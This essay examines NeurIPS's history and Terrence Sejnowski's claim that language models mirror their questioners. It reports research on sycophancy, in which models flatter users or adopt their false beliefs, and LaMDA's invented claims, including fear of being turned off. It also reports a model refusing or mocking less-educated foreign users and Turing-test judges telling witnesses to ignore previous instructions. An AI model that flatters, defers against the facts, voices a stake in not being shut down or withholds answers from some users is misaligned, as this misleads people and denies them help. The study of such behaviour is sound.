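The conference received about 3,200 submissions in 2017, based on Synced's figures of 679 accepted papers and a 21% acceptance rate. Submissions rose to just under 9,500 in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Attendance rose from about 8,000 in 2017 to about 13,000 in 2019. In December 2024, more than 16,000 people came to Vancouver and nearly 3,000 took part online, Caltech Magazine reported.

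Part of the explanation is that the conference never tied itself to one method. When many researchers turned from neural networks to statistics in the 1990s, it included their work, and the statistician Leo Breiman sat on its board from 1994 to 2005. So a large community interested in learning from data was already meeting there when neural networks became popular again. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students presented a network there that had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies began to hire from the conference and pay for a presence there. The paper that introduced the transformer appeared there in 2017.

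Machine learning also suits a yearly conference better than neuroscience does. A researcher with a standard data set and enough computers can try an idea and measure the improvement within months, and others can repeat the test. An experiment on a monkey may take years, and biologists usually need journal papers to get jobs and grants. Once both groups could submit as much as they liked, machine learning researchers were bound to fill the programme, even if nobody intended it.

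The foundation's description of itself has changed accordingly. In its tax return for the year to May 2024, it still referred to the "biological, technological, mathematical" and theoretical aspects of neural information processing. On its website, NeurIPS (2026) defines its purpose as the exchange of research advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning, without mentioning biology. Sejnowski is the only officer or board member that year who lists a biological institute as his affiliation.

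Neuroscientists can still submit papers, and they also have their own meeting, Cosyne. The loss of contact between them and the engineers is harder to measure. When everyone met in a single room, an engineer had to sit through a talk on the visual cortex, and a physiologist through one on chips. With thousands of papers in parallel sessions, either can now spend a week at the conference without encountering the other's subject. Sejnowski built his career on the belief that the two groups had a common problem, and the institution he leads now gives them fewer chances to test that belief. He could reply that few people would ever have taken part in the exchange, and that a conference devoted to it would have stayed small.

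### The name

By 2018 the old worry about the acronym had returned, and complaints about how men at the conference treated women made it more pressing. Critics objected that NIPS invited jokes about nipples and was a slur against Japanese people. The board polled the community and announced in October 2018 that it would keep the name, because opinion was divided and no clearly better alternative had emerged.

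Sejnowski defended the board's decision to keep the abbreviation "NIPS". In the board's press release, he said that everyone in the community should find the conference welcoming and open, and that he was encouraged by the changes already made. That year the conference had introduced a code of conduct, two chairs for inclusion and diversity, and support for childcare. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech, started a petition against the decision, and many people began to write "NeurIPS" instead. In November the board adopted "NeurIPS" as the official abbreviation but kept the conference's full name.

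The critics had the stronger argument. Familiarity was almost the only reason to keep the name, and changing it had almost no downside. The board was slow, but it reversed its decision in less than a month, and the petition had more effect than the poll.

### Impact statements and ethics review

In 2020 the program chairs, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell, Hsuan-Tien Lin and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, required every paper to include a broader impact statement discussing the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. Authors with purely theoretical results could write that such a discussion did not apply. Supporters hoped it would make researchers think about misuse before they published. Sceptics replied that specialists in optimisation have no special knowledge of society, and that most authors would write a few harmless sentences to satisfy the rule.

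The next year's chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist that covered possible negative effects on society, the limits of the results, consent from people whose data was used, and reproducibility. An honest "no" was not by itself grounds for rejection. Ticking a box takes less thought than writing a paragraph, but reviewers can check the answer against the paper more easily than they can check speculation. Both the statement and the checklist depend on authors to notice the dangers of their own research.

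In ethics review, people with relevant expertise examine papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged as worrying. The 2026 organising committee has ethics review chairs and a scientific integrity chair. The menu of NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* has separate links to a code of ethics for research and a code of conduct for how people treat one another.

Two of the 2020 program chairs, Lin and Ranzato, have since joined the foundation's board, which helps oversee the conference. But the 2020 chairs introduced the statements and the 2021 chairs replaced them, so neither decision is evidence of Sejnowski's own view of the dangers of AI.

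### Who may take part

Visa problems had limited attendance for years before sanctions became an issue. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born neuroscientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he has never been to NeurIPS, partly because of the difficulty of getting an American visa. In 2025 the conference met in Mexico City as well as San Diego, and in December 2026 it is due to meet in Sydney, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris.

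The 2026 dispute was over a handbook the conference published on 23 March, which said that American law barred the foundation from accepting papers from sanctioned people and institutions. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* gives the reasoning that reviewing, editing and publishing a paper are services, which the law forbids Americans to provide to anyone on the list of "Specially Designated Nationals". But the handbook linked to a government search tool that also covers several other lists, including one of companies in which Americans may not invest. If the rule applied to all of those lists, it shut out Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026).

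On 25 March the China Computer Federation responded to NeurIPS's sanctions policy by telling its researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference, and threatened to remove it from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation followed a day later. These dates come from *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped paying for scientists to attend and said it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers in its evaluations. Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review, and Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

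The foundation had a great deal to lose, because in 2025 China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). On 27 March, four days after the handbook came out, NeurIPS apologised, corrected the link and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It took responsibility "as an organization" and said that the year's organising committee was saddened to learn of the mistake. The error therefore lay with the permanent body that Sejnowski heads, but the volunteer organisers had to face the anger. No individual's name appears on the apology, which does not explain what part he or any other officer played. Two years earlier, the foundation had spent only $5,426 on legal fees for the year, which may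 have been too little for a conference with so many authors in a rival country.

The narrower rule remains. The Wire China describes the list as one of drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but Global Times counts 873 Chinese entities on it. Roudi thought the foundation should at least tell researchers whether it had asked the government for exemptions. A rough precedent dates from 2004, when the Treasury office that administers sanctions reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba.

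Some Chinese scientists kept declining invitations to oversee reviews after the apology, and the China Association for Science and Technology had already redirected its travel money to other conferences. Roudi and Zador both favour moving such events out of the United States. Meeting in Sydney makes the conference easier to attend for people who cannot get an American visa, but it does not change which papers the organisers may accept, because the foundation that publishes them is still in California.

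## The claim that language models mirror their questioners

Sejnowski came to the argument over large language models through an article in *The Economist*, which he read in June 2022, before he had tried one himself, as he recalled in *Part 4*, a post in his online newsletter. By 28 July he had posted a paper, *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), which *Neural Computation* published the following February. The paper proposes that the apparent intelligence of such a model may be the questioner's, reflected back. Its later part turns to a separate subject, a plan for machines that could act on their own.

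Sejnowski began with three recent interviews with language models, in which the interviewers had come to incompatible conclusions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, talked to LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, and thought it understood a good deal. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, also talked to LaMDA and decided that it was a person. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender questioned GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, and found no understanding behind its words. The disagreement was puzzling because all of them knew a lot about computers and the two programs were of broadly the same kind.

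### Agüera y Arcas: statistics can be understanding

In the interview that Sejnowski reprinted, Agüera y Arcas typed in a scene about three children, with stage directions, and stopped repeatedly to ask LaMDA what they were thinking or feeling. Ramesh silently shows his friend Mateo a dandelion and looks at Lucy. LaMDA answered that Ramesh had a flower for her. Lucy accepts it but tells the boys to leave her alone, and LaMDA suggested that Mateo felt guilty because the present seemed to have upset her. Although Agüera y Arcas didn't tell LaMDA how clever to be, the scene itself was a kind of priming, since it read like a short story by someone interested in feelings, and LaMDA answered in the same spirit.

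Agüera y Arcas (2022) argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", contrary to what people imply when they call machine learning "just statistics". He held that concepts are patterns of correlation, association and generalisation, and that a suitable network can learn them from whatever input it gets, whether from eyes, fingertips or text. He cited Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but wrote about her own scheme of colours, which she had built from language and her other senses. In it, pink was a baby's cheek and one of the two reds was the red of hell and hate. He argued that if nobody can describe a test that separates real understanding from fake, we should stop talking about fake understanding.

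His examples are good ones. When he told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", LaMDA said that the bottle had broken. When he dropped a violin on the bowling ball, it was the violin. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the right answer depends on knowing which objects are fragile. He also tried a version of a test that psychologists give to young children. Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and while she is away Bob hides them under a cushion. Where will she look first? LaMDA said she would look in the drawer, which requires keeping Alice's false belief apart from the facts. (Psychologists have published many stories like this one, so a single correct answer can't show whether LaMDA worked it out or had met something very similar.)

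Agüera y Arcas was frank about LaMDA's weaknesses. Its replies to him included claims that its favourite island was Crete and that it loved the smell of spring rain, though it had never been anywhere or smelled anything. He called this "bullshitting" and attributed it to the model's training, which rewarded playing along. Google had trained LaMDA on a few thousand turns of dialogue in which people had rated the answers for being sensible and specific. When the question was about its favourite island, raters gave "I'd have to say Hawaii" a good mark and "I don't know" a bad one.

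### Lemoine: the model is a person

Lemoine and a collaborator began by asking LaMDA whether it would like to work on a project with them. Lemoine then said he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed, saying "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Later it claimed to feel happy and sad at times, and to have a deep fear of being turned off, which it said would be like death. Lemoine believed it and made the transcript public. Google eventually fired him, as The New York Times' *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (2022) reported.

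There is a serious argument for Lemoine's conclusion. Nobody has direct access to another mind, so we credit other people with feelings because of what they say and do. Anyone who accepts that evidence for people needs to explain why it isn't enough for a machine that says the same things. Agüera y Arcas had asked LaMDA if it was a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. LaMDA said that it was not, and added that he couldn't prove he wasn't one either. Agüera y Arcas also recalled that Descartes took animals for machines whose cries were only mechanical responses, a doctrine that people used to excuse cruelty. If Lemoine was wrong, he embarrassed himself and his employer, but wrongly denying that a machine has feelings could mean ignoring real suffering. Agüera y Arcas did not go as far as Lemoine. He thought that no objective answer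 was possible to the question of when an "it" becomes a "who".

LaMDA's statements about its own feelings are very weak evidence that it has any. A program that has learned to give sensible, specific answers to personal questions will claim to have feelings whether it has them or not, just as LaMDA claimed to have a favourite island. Lemoine's first question about sentience also contained the answer he was looking for. The published transcript joins several sessions together, and some of the interviewers' questions were edited for readability, though LaMDA's answers were not. Those edits make it harder to judge how much the questions shaped the answers.

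### Hofstadter: clueless about its own cluelessness

Hofstadter, best known for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had argued for decades that minds emerge from trillions of tiny computations in the brain, so he had no objection in principle to a thinking machine. He described in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* how he and Bender tried to catch GPT-3 out with absurd questions. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave 18 hours and 33 minutes. They asked when Egypt had been transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, and it gave a date in October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into an infinite number of parts.

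Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about and didn't realize this. He argued that most people ask a language model questions that somebody has already answered in public, so a correct reply could come from either understanding or a huge store of text. An absurd question can distinguish between them, because nobody has written about moving Egypt across a bridge. Someone who understands what a country and a bridge are sees the problem immediately. GPT-3 didn't see it, so Hofstadter concluded that it had text but no concepts.

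Hofstadter did not report what instructions, if any, GPT-3 had received before the questions, or the settings he had used. He wrote that a system combining language with sight, hearing and action might one day recognise absurdity, and that consciousness was at least decades away, "but please don't hold me to this". A year later he had changed his mind about the technology. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and that this just showed he was naive.

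### The mirror

Sejnowski thought that the three conclusions differed so much because the conversations did. A language model has learned from the writing of scientists, novelists, cranks and comedians, and can continue a conversation in the manner of any of them. The questioner's words narrow the choice because they are part of the text the model continues. Agüera y Arcas wrote a subtle scene about other people's feelings and got subtle remarks about feelings. Lemoine asked about sentience and got answers written as if by a sentient being. Hofstadter and Bender asked GPT-3 nonsense questions and got nonsense answers.

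Sejnowski called this effect the *reverse Turing test*, after the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a person converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models can now pass Turing's test when prompted to adopt a persona. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that judges did no better than chance against three systems prompted this way, though GPT-4o without a persona did not pass. In Sejnowski's version, the human thinks he is examining the machine, but the machine's replies reveal how intelligent the human is and what he believes. A reader of the three interviews may therefore learn more about the interviewers than about the models.

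He also compared the models to the Mirror of Erised in the first Harry Potter book, which shows people what they most want but offers neither knowledge nor truth. The comparison fits Lemoine closely. It also fits Hofstadter up to a point, because he looked for hollowness in the models and found it, and he wrote that he had never expected "or wished" to see machines do what they were now doing.

The paper alternates between two different claims, that a language model mirrors its questioner's desires and that it mirrors his intelligence. If the second were true, Hofstadter should have had one of the best conversations on record, but he had a silly one because he deliberately asked silly questions. Sejnowski could answer that the model can respond only to the intelligence shown in the questions. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim more modest, because the answers would then depend on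 how a person chooses to write, which may not show how intelligent he is.

The practical advice that follows from the claim is sensible whether or not the claim is true. The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), which announced the journal article, quotes Sejnowski as saying that when he talks to ChatGPT it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back. It also warns that chatbots adopt users' opinions and so strengthen their biases, and that emotional or philosophical questions bring replies of the same kind, which some users will find frightening. Sejnowski compared chatting with a language model to riding a bicycle, which is a wonderful way to travel if you know how, but "otherwise you crash". In the San Diego Business Journal interview *La Jolla Scientist Calls Chatbot Behavior ‘Terra Incognita’*, he advised giving a model a scientist's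 persona before asking it a scientific question.

### Changing the priming

Sejnowski did more than comment on other people's transcripts. He put the question about walking across the Channel to GPT-3 himself, with no preparation, and it gave him a record of 10 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter's figure had been eight hours longer. GPT-3 picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it can invent a different record every time. Then he told it in advance to answer "nonsense" to questions that made no sense, and asked again. This time it answered "nonsense". (The Salk Institute announcement credits him with Hofstadter's figure, and with having tested LaMDA as well, but the trials in his paper are on GPT-3 alone.)

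This experiment damages Hofstadter's argument that GPT-3's absurd answers showed it could not tell sense from nonsense. Sejnowski changed only the text before the question, not the network, and the absurd answer disappeared. So the first answer showed how GPT-3 responded to an apparently ordinary quiz, rather than what it was capable of. In such a quiz, the questions have answers and the contestant is supposed to give them.

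The exchange about walking across the English Channel gives less support to the mirror hypothesis. Sejnowski told GPT-3 to say "nonsense" where appropriate, but didn't tell it that this question was such a case. If the model distinguished the absurd question from the sensible ones, that ability came from its weights, not from anything he had typed. A mirror adds nothing of its own, so a better comparison might be an actor who will play a fool or a scholar on request, but who has to have read widely to play the scholar.

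Whether GPT-3 really could sort the questions is uncertain, and one successful answer doesn't settle it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, describes a fuller version of the trial. The poster told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, tossed a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real one or one of Hofstadter and Bender's, and left all the settings alone. It was his first and only attempt, and GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart. (He also pointed out that a Sudanese refugee nearly did walk across the Channel in 2015. The man went through the rail tunnel, so that question was a poor choice of nonsense in the first place.)

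Readers then tried their own questions, with mixed results. In the table below, "nonsense" stands for "yo be real". Most of the answers in the third column are the version with the highest probability under GPT-3, out of 20 it generated.

| Question | Told to flag nonsense | Same instruction, different settings | Also told it could say "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who were Warren Harding's great-grandparents? | nonsense | two names, apparently wrong | don't know |
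| Can ten elephants fit in one Tesla? | no | nonsense | no |
| When was the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa built? | nonsense | no record of one | don't know |
| How large was the house Lysander Spooner grew up in? | nonsense | no record of its size | don't know |

Harding was an American president and Spooner a nineteenth-century political writer, so the first and last questions are obscure but sensible. A reader who gave GPT-3 the simplest instruction found that it called both nonsense, and concluded that it couldn't distinguish a meaningless question from one it had no answer to. Another reader blamed the settings, and got better answers by changing them. When the first reader allowed "don't know" as a reply, GPT-3 used it sensibly for both questions, but in a further run with the same instruction it again called the Harding question nonsense. These results suggest that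 priming strongly affects a model's answers and that a few trials reveal little about its knowledge.

One commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* offered a more fundamental defence of Hofstadter, that a warning about nonsense makes the task much easier. Suppose that, in ordinary text, one question in 10,000 is nonsense, and that GPT-3 has picked up this rate. Before it calls a question nonsense, it should be fairly sure, say 80%. By Bayes' rule,

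odds after seeing the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier those words would be in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and have to reach 4 to 1, so the evidence must be about 40,000 times likelier under nonsense. Now suppose the warning raises the starting probability to one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. The evidence then only has to be eight times likelier. A crude trick could supply that much, such as noticing that "Obama" and "prime number" seldom occur together. Getting past the first threshold takes something more like a grasp of the subject.

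The commenter's figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. It leaves Hofstadter with a narrower claim, which the priming trials do not refute, that GPT-3 needed a warning to notice that fried eggs don't eat breakfast and a person doesn't. Others on the forum replied that GPT-3 was imitating a kind of document in which every question gets an answer, rather than checking for nonsense. They also reported that ChatGPT, which came out that November, handled Hofstadter's questions without a warning. If so, a change in the training had the same effect as Sejnowski's one-sentence warning, which fits badly with the idea that a coherent answer depends only on a coherent question.

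### How much the interviews can prove

The three interviews are weak evidence that language models mirror their questioners. They are a handful of conversations with two models, both from 2022 or earlier, and the interviewers chose which parts to publish. Hofstadter differed from the two Google employees in his questions, purpose and opinions, but he also used a different model, GPT-3, while they used LaMDA. LaMDA was specially trained for conversation. According to Agüera y Arcas, it also produced about twenty candidate replies at a time and used the same network to choose among them. If LaMDA was better at conversation, that alone would explain why its two users were impressed and Hofstadter was not.

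The comparison between Agüera y Arcas and Lemoine is cleaner because both used LaMDA, but of the three, these two reached the most similar conclusions. Both thought that something remarkable was happening, and they differed mainly over what to call it. Their disagreement was more about philosophy than about differences in LaMDA's replies, since both received replies claiming that it was conscious.

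Sejnowski wrote that a language model's apparent intelligence "may" be a reflection of the interviewer's, and he suggested a way to test this. Human raters would read interviews and judge the intelligence of both the interviewer and the model, to see whether the two were correlated. Such a test would improve on three anecdotes. A rater who sees a whole conversation may think better of the model because the questions were interesting, so different people should rate the questions and the answers. All the interviewers should use the same model with the same settings. Some questions should have answers that can be marked right or wrong, because a model that writes in an educated style for educated people may not be more accurate. The paper has no results from such a test, and its evidence is the published interviews and Sejnowski's own trials.

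Sejnowski was editor-in-chief of *Neural Computation* when it published the article, as the last line of the Salk Institute announcement mentions, which raises the question of who decided to accept it. The San Diego Business Journal called the journal peer-reviewed, and Sejnowski thanked reviewers in general terms in the preprint's acknowledgments. Neither the acknowledgments nor the announcement names an editor who handled the paper in his place. He revised the preprint eight times between July and November 2022, which may reflect demanding reviewers or an effort to keep up with a fast-moving subject. Editors do publish in their own journals, and there is no sign of anything improper. But readers can't check how independent the review was, so the paper's publication in a respected journal should add little to their confidence in the hypothesis.

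## How well the mirror claim holds up

Sejnowski's mirror metaphor covers three claims that need different evidence. The *adaptation claim* is that a language model adjusts its style, role and expressed opinions to its user. The *disagreement claim* is that intelligent observers reach opposite verdicts on a model because they question it differently. The *empty-model claim* is that a model has little intelligence beyond what the questioner puts in.

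In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, Sejnowski makes the adaptation claim outright. He writes that a model can take on any persona and will deepen a view that its user holds passionately. He is more careful about the disagreement claim. He says priming "can contribute" to the divergence among the interviews, but he also gives another cause. Intelligence and consciousness have no accepted definitions, so two interviewers may disagree about what behaviour would count as either. The empty-model claim appears most plainly in the abstract, where he says apparent intelligence "may in fact be a mirror that reflects the intelligence of the interviewer". Taken literally, this means the model has no intelligence of its own. But elsewhere in the paper he calls the models superhuman at extracting information from text, and says that general intelligence seems to be emerging in them.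 So although his best-known sentence suggests the empty-model claim, he does not hold it consistently.

Some readers have taken the hypothesis in this sense. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), for example, calls it "proved" because the same question gets very different answers after different priming, but those trials support only the adaptation claim.

### How models adapt to their users

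The best evidence of adaptation comes from research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the tests, which used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models, on average, told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

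In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set to either affirm them or not. Afterwards, those who got the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and thought its answers were better. Companies train their models partly on what users like, so they have little incentive to remove the flattery.

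Flattery isn't quite the same as reflection, though. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the model's reply assures him that he did what was right for him. A faithful mirror would have reflected his guilt. The reply instead offers what he would like to hear, which fits Sejnowski's comparison with the Mirror of Erised but not the idea that a model returns whatever the user brings to it.

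Models also defer to users on matters of fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven families of models, in which a bare statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led to agreement with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. The effect depends heavily on how the user presents the error. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of adding a user's wrong suggestion to a problem. The most damaging reduced average accuracy by 34% of its normal level, and the others by 11% and 7%. Even in the worst case, the models kept about two thirds of their normal accuracy, whereas a model that only mirrored the user would have kept none.

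Language models are most likely to adopt a user's error when they are unsure of the answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared answers to the same questions before and after the user stated a false belief. With reasoning switched on, so that the model works through the problem before it answers, Alibaba's Qwen changed 56.1% of its initially uncertain answers to match the user's error, and ByteDance's Doubao changed 39.8%. Reasoning made this kind of change more likely. Telling the models not to be sycophantic did not improve the accuracy of Doubao or of a third model, DeepSeek.

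Sycophancy may have less to do with the user than the word suggests. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that a model might be swayed by any new claim in its prompt, whoever made it. The paper tests this on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic by keeping a wrong statement fixed and changing only its source. If a stranger's opinion sways a model as much as the user's does, part of what looks like deference is ordinary use of context.

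All these experiments vary what the user believes, but Sejnowski's claim is also about how able the user is. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) came closer to testing that in *Lost in Translation*. They took real requests that Chinese users had made to chatbots and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of skill, so that the quality of the writing varied while the request stayed roughly the same. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models whose weights anyone can download. The replies reproduced the requests' poor organisation and thin vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes.

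They also found that a one-point improvement in one aspect of the writing, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, on a five-point scale. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. For the most influential aspect, moving from the bottom of the writing scale to the top, a three-point improvement, would correspond to a rise of about 0.42, twice the gain from the larger model. This supports Sejnowski's advice to write carefully. However, another language model did the grading, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human graders (a correlation of 0.55). The pattern was also uneven, since users who wrote with better grammar and spelling got replies that scored slightly lower for language.

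Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with those to the same questions alone. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did worse when the description suggested little formal education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. Some refusals were openly mocking, and one included the remark that the question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village.

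Companies have since replaced all three models, and the invented descriptions were close to caricature. But the result separates a model's knowledge from how much of it a given user sees, a difference that the mirror metaphor blurs. Claude Opus had the same knowledge for every user, and it withheld many answers from some users that it gave to others.

### The questioner and the prompt

Sejnowski's proposed rater test looks for a correlation between questioner and model. The largest body of evidence of that kind comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, drew on a million conversations from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the replies. The average estimates for prompts and replies had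 a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across the American states.

That near-perfect match is much weaker evidence for the mirror claim than it looks. Country averages hide the differences between individuals and usually correlate more closely than individual results do. Claude also rated both sides of the conversation. The subject alone could produce much of the match. Requests about software averaged 13.8 years for both prompts and replies, while requests for help with everyday life averaged 9.1 for prompts and 9.4 for replies. Anyone who asks about a database bug will get a reply full of database terms, however clever they are. The estimates also measure reading difficulty, not whether Claude was right. Claude succeeded less often in countries where people wrote more sophisticated prompts, perhaps because they were attempting harder tasks.

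The three-party Turing test by Jones and Bergen is better controlled. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. The judges were 126 students in San Diego and 158 paid participants recruited online. Some of the models had a *persona prompt* telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others were given only some background information and told to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human, so 50% means judges could not tell them apart.

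| System | Persona prompt | Student judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% |

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 41 points with the students and 34 with the online judges, and Llama's by 19 and 18. The researchers wrote that prompt, and the judges never saw it. This is good evidence that priming a model with a few lines of text can greatly change the impression it makes on the same questioner, but not that the model mirrors the questioner's own mind.

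Jones and Bergen also looked for traits that made some judges better than others. Age, knowledge of language models and experience with chatbots had no consistent effect in the two groups. In a later version with 205 online participants and a 15-minute limit, GPT-5 with the persona prompt fooled the judges 59% of the time. Education, gender and the other traits they measured did not predict accuracy in that version either. If the reverse Turing test measured the questioner, one would expect some trait of this kind to predict accuracy.

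However, every system in the table fooled students less often than it fooled the other group of judges, by between 7 and 21 points. For Llama, changing the judges made about as much difference as the persona prompt. The students shared a campus with the people the machines were competing against, and could ask about slang and places to have lunch. The prompts for the two groups also differed slightly, so the gap isn't good evidence that the students were more intelligent.

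What judges typed may have mattered more than who they were. Those who wrote something strange, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often. This supports using Hofstadter's absurd questions to expose a machine, although skilful judges may simply have preferred such tricks. The test also measures whether a model seems human, not whether it seems intelligent. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and nobody measured the judges' intelligence.

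*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) also uses the image of a mirror, but it argues that fluent first-person replies trigger our ordinary habit of recognising other minds, so the observer supplies much of the mind he then finds. If so, two people could read the same transcript and reach opposite conclusions, whereas Sejnowski's explanation requires the transcripts to differ because of who asked the questions. He is probably right that the questions explain part of the disagreement between Hofstadter and the two Google employees, but neither the usage data nor the Turing test shows that the questioner's intelligence explains any of it.

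### What the model contributes

A direct way to test the empty-model claim is to give different models the same questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

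The highly skilled mathematicians who wrote the problems were just as skilled in 2025, so if a model only reflected the expertise in the question, the earlier models would have done as well as the later one. The corrections to the problems can't account for the rise either. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored 58% on the original set, not 5%. Most of the improvement must come from the models and the software around them. A high score doesn't show that a model can choose a problem worth solving, and it has no bearing on consciousness, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine has little ability of its own.

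Sejnowski's own earlier trials with GPT-3 also suggest that it does more than mirror its user. *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* describes how he told it that it was a neuroscientist and asked it to summarise one of his technical abstracts for a second-grade student, a child of about seven. It missed some subtleties, but he judged the result much better than anything he could have written for such a reader, "even though I am a lot smarter than GPT-3". If GPT-3 had only mirrored him, it could not have outdone him. In another trial he told it to explain why a question was nonsense, but he did not supply the explanations. When asked how many angels fit on a pin, it gave a good one, that angels are not physical beings and do not occupy space. When asked how tall an ant is, it gave a silly one, that the question was nonsense because ants vary in size.

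The best reply on Sejnowski's behalf is that a model may have a capability but display it only when the user draws it out. He comes close to saying this when he remarks that people play better tennis against a stronger opponent. The player already has the skill but has no occasion to use it against a weak opponent. Appel and colleagues say much the same of Claude, which can give highly sophisticated responses but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) adds that more experienced users are more likely to get successful responses, though people who found Claude useful may also be the ones who kept using it. The refusals that Poole-Dayan and her co-authors recorded also fit this reply.

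This position is sensible, but it changes how the mirror hypothesis can be used. If users draw out ability that a model already has, an impressive conversation is still evidence of that ability, while a disappointing one is only weak evidence against it. To dismiss impressive performances as the questioner's own cleverness, someone would have to claim that the model is empty, which is false for mathematics at least.

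Sejnowski doesn't seem to want to dismiss language models. In a 2024 CXOTalk interview, *AI, Deep Learning, and the Future of Work*, he said of AI that "it's really in some way already super intelligent", because it can take in far more knowledge than any one person. He also called it a tool, and said that language models don't think the way humans do and have no inner life. His example was a study of skin lesions in which a panel of experts and an AI program each classified about 90% correctly, while doctors who used the program reached 98%. He explained that the program had seen more of the rare conditions, while the doctors knew the common ones more deeply. The program classified images and was not a language model, but the lesson he drew contradicts the mirror claim. If the program had only reflected what the doctors knew, using it would not have made them more accurate.

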